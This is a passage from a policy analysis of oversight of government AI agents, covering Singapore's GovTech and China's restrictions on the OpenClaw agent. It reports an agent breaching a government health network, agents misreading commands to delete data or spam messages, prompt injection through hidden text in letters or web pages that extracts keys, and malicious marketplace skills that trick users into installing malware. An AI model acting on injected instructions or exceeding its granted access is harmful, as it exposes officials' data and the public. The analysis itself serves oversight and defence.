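GovTech's position gives it advantages as an overseer. It can build logging and access limits into one shared platform, so 50 agencies do not each have to add their own. Its engineers know the old databases that agents have to work with. Unlike CISA, it can monitor agents on its own platform without first suspecting a compromise.

The disadvantage is that GovTech may be judging its own products. GovTech's Responsible AI team developed the method with feedback from the ministry and CSA, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. GovTech also builds AI Assistant Desk and is developing the tool that will test government systems for weaknesses. Its staff could face pressure to score a risk as a 3 instead of a 4 when a release is due. Even without such pressure, engineers who overlooked the risk of hidden text in a scanned letter when designing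 an agent might overlook it again when testing. A mistake in a platform for 150,000 people would also spread much further than a mistake in one department.

Agencies can get some outside scrutiny by hiring private security testers through a bulk tender, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. The testers can bring fresh ideas, but an agency that chooses what they examine could leave out its AI agents. CSA is a separate body with the right expertise, but it is not a complete outsider because it helped with GovTech's method and took part in the trial with Google.

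The Auditor-General, who audits public bodies and reports to the President and Parliament, is further removed from these projects. The Auditor-General could sample agents from GovTech's registry, compare their declared capabilities with their logs, and have outside specialists attack the agents. Auditors could also examine risks scored just below the thresholds, where an assessor under pressure would be most likely to adjust a score.

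Outside scrutiny also matters because the government may not hear about an attack promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health system, which Tan describes as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). Singapore's digital minister said in October that no agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. This doesn't rule out an attack, since Australia could have said the same in July, a month after its breach. Singapore's government is reviewing its rules on reporting incidents and studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

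## China's restrictions on the OpenClaw agent in state bodies

In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly barred some staff of state agencies and banks from installing OpenClaw, going further than Singapore, which only advised organisations on how to use it.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. Users send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight. To do this, it needs access to their files, accounts and keys. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons that tell it how to do particular tasks. Many skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

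OpenClaw quickly became easy to install in China. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in early February that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers to run it. Tencent also held a free set-up session in Shenzhen, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. Others charged to install it, and Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *Safety Tips for Using OpenClaw* warned that a paid installer could leave malware behind. People who have to pay for installation are also unlikely to know which settings are dangerous.

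### What the authorities published

The National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued a warning about OpenClaw on 5 February. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, followed on 10 March. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile". By 12 March, the NVDB had also released a list of recommendations, *Six Dos and Six Don'ts for Using the "Lobster"* (NVDB, 2026), whose title refers to OpenClaw's logo.

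A national centre for industrial information security published *Risk Warning on the Use of OpenClaw in Industry* (2026) the same day. CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China later issued guidelines (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

| Date in 2026 | Issued by | Addressed to | Main instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB | Organisations and users | Close unnecessary public access; review permissions and keys |
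| 10 March | CNCERT | Institutions and individuals | Strengthen network controls; manage plug-ins strictly; install updates |
| By 12 March | NVDB | Companies, party and government bodies, individuals | Allow no unapproved agents on internal networks; test before use; keep full logs |
| 12 March | Industrial security centre | Industrial companies | In principle, grant no system-level permissions; never connect the agent directly to control networks |
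| 22 March | CNCERT and the association | Individuals, companies, cloud providers, developers | Individuals should keep it off everyday work computers and not give it administrator rights |

None of these documents bans OpenClaw from government. NVDB uses the word "prohibit" for unapproved agents on internal networks, but in recommendations with no stated penalties. It also advises party and government bodies to protect themselves with security software, which suggests the ministry expected some of them to keep using the agent.

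NVDB also tells users not to let the agent read untrusted documents, which a benefits office could not avoid.

### What anonymous sources described

The evidence for a ban comes from The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 11 March. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the previous few days. The notices warned them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, but the details varied:

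- Some employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the organisation's network.
- Others could use it if they obtained approval first.
- Several recipients had to tell their superiors about existing installations, so that someone could check and possibly remove them.
- One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. The sources described a private announcement, so outsiders cannot check its wording, who issued it or how many organisations received it.

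Later headlines made the restrictions sound more uniform. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* relies on the Bloomberg story, so it does not independently confirm a general ban. The article also cites a South China Morning Post report that the central bank had issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

### The security grounds

Many installations were open to the internet. Older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any network address by default, and Cui reports that remote access did not require authentication. An outsider who found such an installation could take control of the agent without stealing a password. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw Security Risks* cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 exposed installations in February. Shanghai Jian Qiao University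 later reported more than 340,000 worldwide. The two counts may have used different methods, so they don't show that exposure more than doubled. Neither shows how many installations were in Chinese government offices.

CNCERT was also concerned about the agent's broad permissions. It warned that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that make OpenClaw reveal the keys stored on a computer. This is the same kind of attack as the doctored letter, but it could do more damage because an agent on an official's own computer may be able to reach everything the official can, including email, saved passwords and open case files.

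An agent with this much access can also do harm without an attacker. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) reports CNCERT's warning that OpenClaw might misunderstand a command and delete emails or important production data. Bloomberg mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage.

Security may not have been the only motive. Bloomberg suggests that Beijing was also worried about losing control of a potentially groundbreaking technology, as it had been when China's internet companies grew powerful.

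### Counting malicious add-ons

CNCERT also warned about publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and about malicious add-ons. In its reply to NIST, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited 824 malicious skills out of about 10,700 on ClawHub, a figure from Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). Koi sells protection against such software, but it describes its first audit in detail. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, and personally checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which apparently belonged to a single campaign.

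The skills in that campaign had professional-looking pages that told users to install a missing "prerequisite". On Windows this was a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus software could not scan. On a Mac it was a script to paste into the command line. Both installed malware that could steal passwords and keys. NVDB's list warns against skills that use much the same methods, asking users to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.

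Koi published the larger figure, 824 malicious skills, in an update on 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi attributed the increase to continued scanning and did not say whether a person had checked each new finding. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had apparently fallen from 11.9 per cent (341/2,857) to about 7.7 per cent (824/10,700). This comparison is rough because Koi had asked ClawHub to remove the first batch, so the 824 may include skills that were no longer available. Koi also counted skills, not installations, so its figures don't show how many people were affected.

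The foundation was partly wrong when it told NIST that the skills opened backdoors and that anyone who downloaded one had been compromised. Koi's first audit lists only two skills with hidden backdoors, and in the main campaign the malware ran only after someone followed the instructions to install it.

Other researchers counted very different numbers of malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them, or 57 per cent. Publishing a skill required only an account more than a week old. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan in which researchers confirmed 76 highly malicious skills by hand but did not have time to check everything their tools had flagged.

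Automated scanners often disagree too. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis that ran three scanners on 67,453 skill submissions. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80 per cent triggered only one scanner and 0.69 per cent triggered all three. A public agency that relied on one scanner could therefore miss many attacks, which is a good reason to allow only tools from a trusted registry.

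### Official support in the same months

While national bodies issued warnings, local governments promoted the agent. Over the weekend of 7–8 March, Shenzhen's Futian district launched its own OpenClaw-based system, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). Officials nicknamed it "Government Lobster".

China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the system reviews seven types of document from people who want to change a health permit. It gives staff an opinion within minutes, while a manual check could take a full working day. Like the benefits agent, it reads material from the public, so an applicant could try to hijack it with a doctored document. Staff receive its opinion for reference, which gives some protection if they read the documents themselves.

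Xiao Yanghua, the chief scientist of the company that built the system, said it was securely integrated into the government's external network. Xiao has an interest in presenting it as safe, and the article gives no test results.

On 7 March the Longgang District Government in Shenzhen proposed subsidies for OpenClaw projects. Its draft *Measures to Support OpenClaw and OPC* (2026) would let each company recover up to 40 per cent of the cost of buying or building an OpenClaw system, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. The draft would also reward demonstration projects, including those in government services. Two days later, a district in Wuxi proposed support of up to 5 million yuan.

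These local policies fitted a national goal. China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes a target of more than 70 per cent uptake of intelligent devices and agents by 2027. The state research academy CAICT had also noted in its December 2025 *Research Report on the Development of Government Agents* that national policy encouraged public bodies to explore agents.

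The warnings and the subsidies conflict less than they seem to, because NVDB objected to unapproved agents on internal networks, while Futian had commissioned its system and put it on a government network. But official approval shows only that somebody is responsible for the system, and Futian's agent could still have excessive permissions or follow instructions hidden in an application.

### From warnings to national policy

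On 8 May, three national bodies, including the internet regulator and the industry ministry, issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) describes plans to manage permissions, govern agents in tiers, monitor risks, and test and certify agents. Huanqiu's commentary *Why Set Rules for AI That Can Do Work?* cites the risks that OpenClaw had exposed as part of the background to the policy.

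If the authorities carry out these plans, agencies could choose an agent based on test results instead of a product's name. No public source shows that the authorities have approved a version of OpenClaw for government use or withdrawn the notices that Bloomberg described. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install but still left its protective sandbox off by default.

China also has a more centralised alternative. National guidelines from October 2025, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), direct lower levels of government to use AI systems that higher levels have already built. The guidelines do not list approved models. Similarly, Shanghai Government Procurement's *Technical Requirements*, part of a tender worth up to 66 million yuan, calls for shared agents on a city-run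 model platform. This approach has much the same advantages and risks as GovTech's shared platform in Singapore.

### Finding unapproved use

Authorities can restrict an agent quickly. About five weeks passed between NVDB's first warning and the Bloomberg story. An authority can tell staff not to install an agent before anyone has measured how often attacks on it succeed, which is useful when thousands of people are installing software with known flaws. But to enforce the rule, it has to find the staff who ignore it.

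In *Checking for Cybersecurity Risks in OpenClaw and Other Open-Source AI Agents*, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences asks users to check whether OpenClaw's usual network port, 18789, is open to the campus network. If it is, they are asked to limit connections to their own computer and turn on authentication. A public body's security team could start by scanning its network for the same port, but the scan would miss agents whose owners had already limited connections this way, as well as a personal phone on a mobile connection.

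A department could estimate how many installations it had missed by comparing two searches. Suppose 60 employees declare that they have installed OpenClaw, and a separate scan finds 40 installations, 24 of which are among those declared. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is:

60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The department has found 76 different installations (60 + 40 − 24), so about 24 are still hidden. The true number would be higher if employees who kept quiet were also better at avoiding the scan. Harsh penalties would make this more likely, so a department that wants an accurate count could promise not to punish anyone who declares an installation within two weeks.

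### What a ban leaves unmeasured

Even a complete count would not measure how secure the department is. A ban treats an agent in a locked-down virtual machine the same as one that anyone on the internet can control. It also provides no information about the agents that staff may use instead.

Restricting OpenClaw by name can leave it unclear which other agents are covered. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all released their own versions, and anyone can copy the open-source code and rename it. Bloomberg's sources mentioned "related apps", but an official might not know whether that included MiniMax's MaxClaw. A rule for any agent that can read office files and send data outside would be clearer, and it would still apply when a new product became popular.

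Requiring approval, as some of the notices reportedly did, would give an overseer more information than a flat ban, because each request could record the agent's owner, permissions and test results. NVDB's list already covers isolation, least privilege and logs, but it does not set a pass mark for the tests, so two departments could approve very different levels of risk. Approval also has to be reasonably quick, because a caseworker who has to wait three months for permission, or has no certified alternative, will be tempted to install the agent on a personal laptop.
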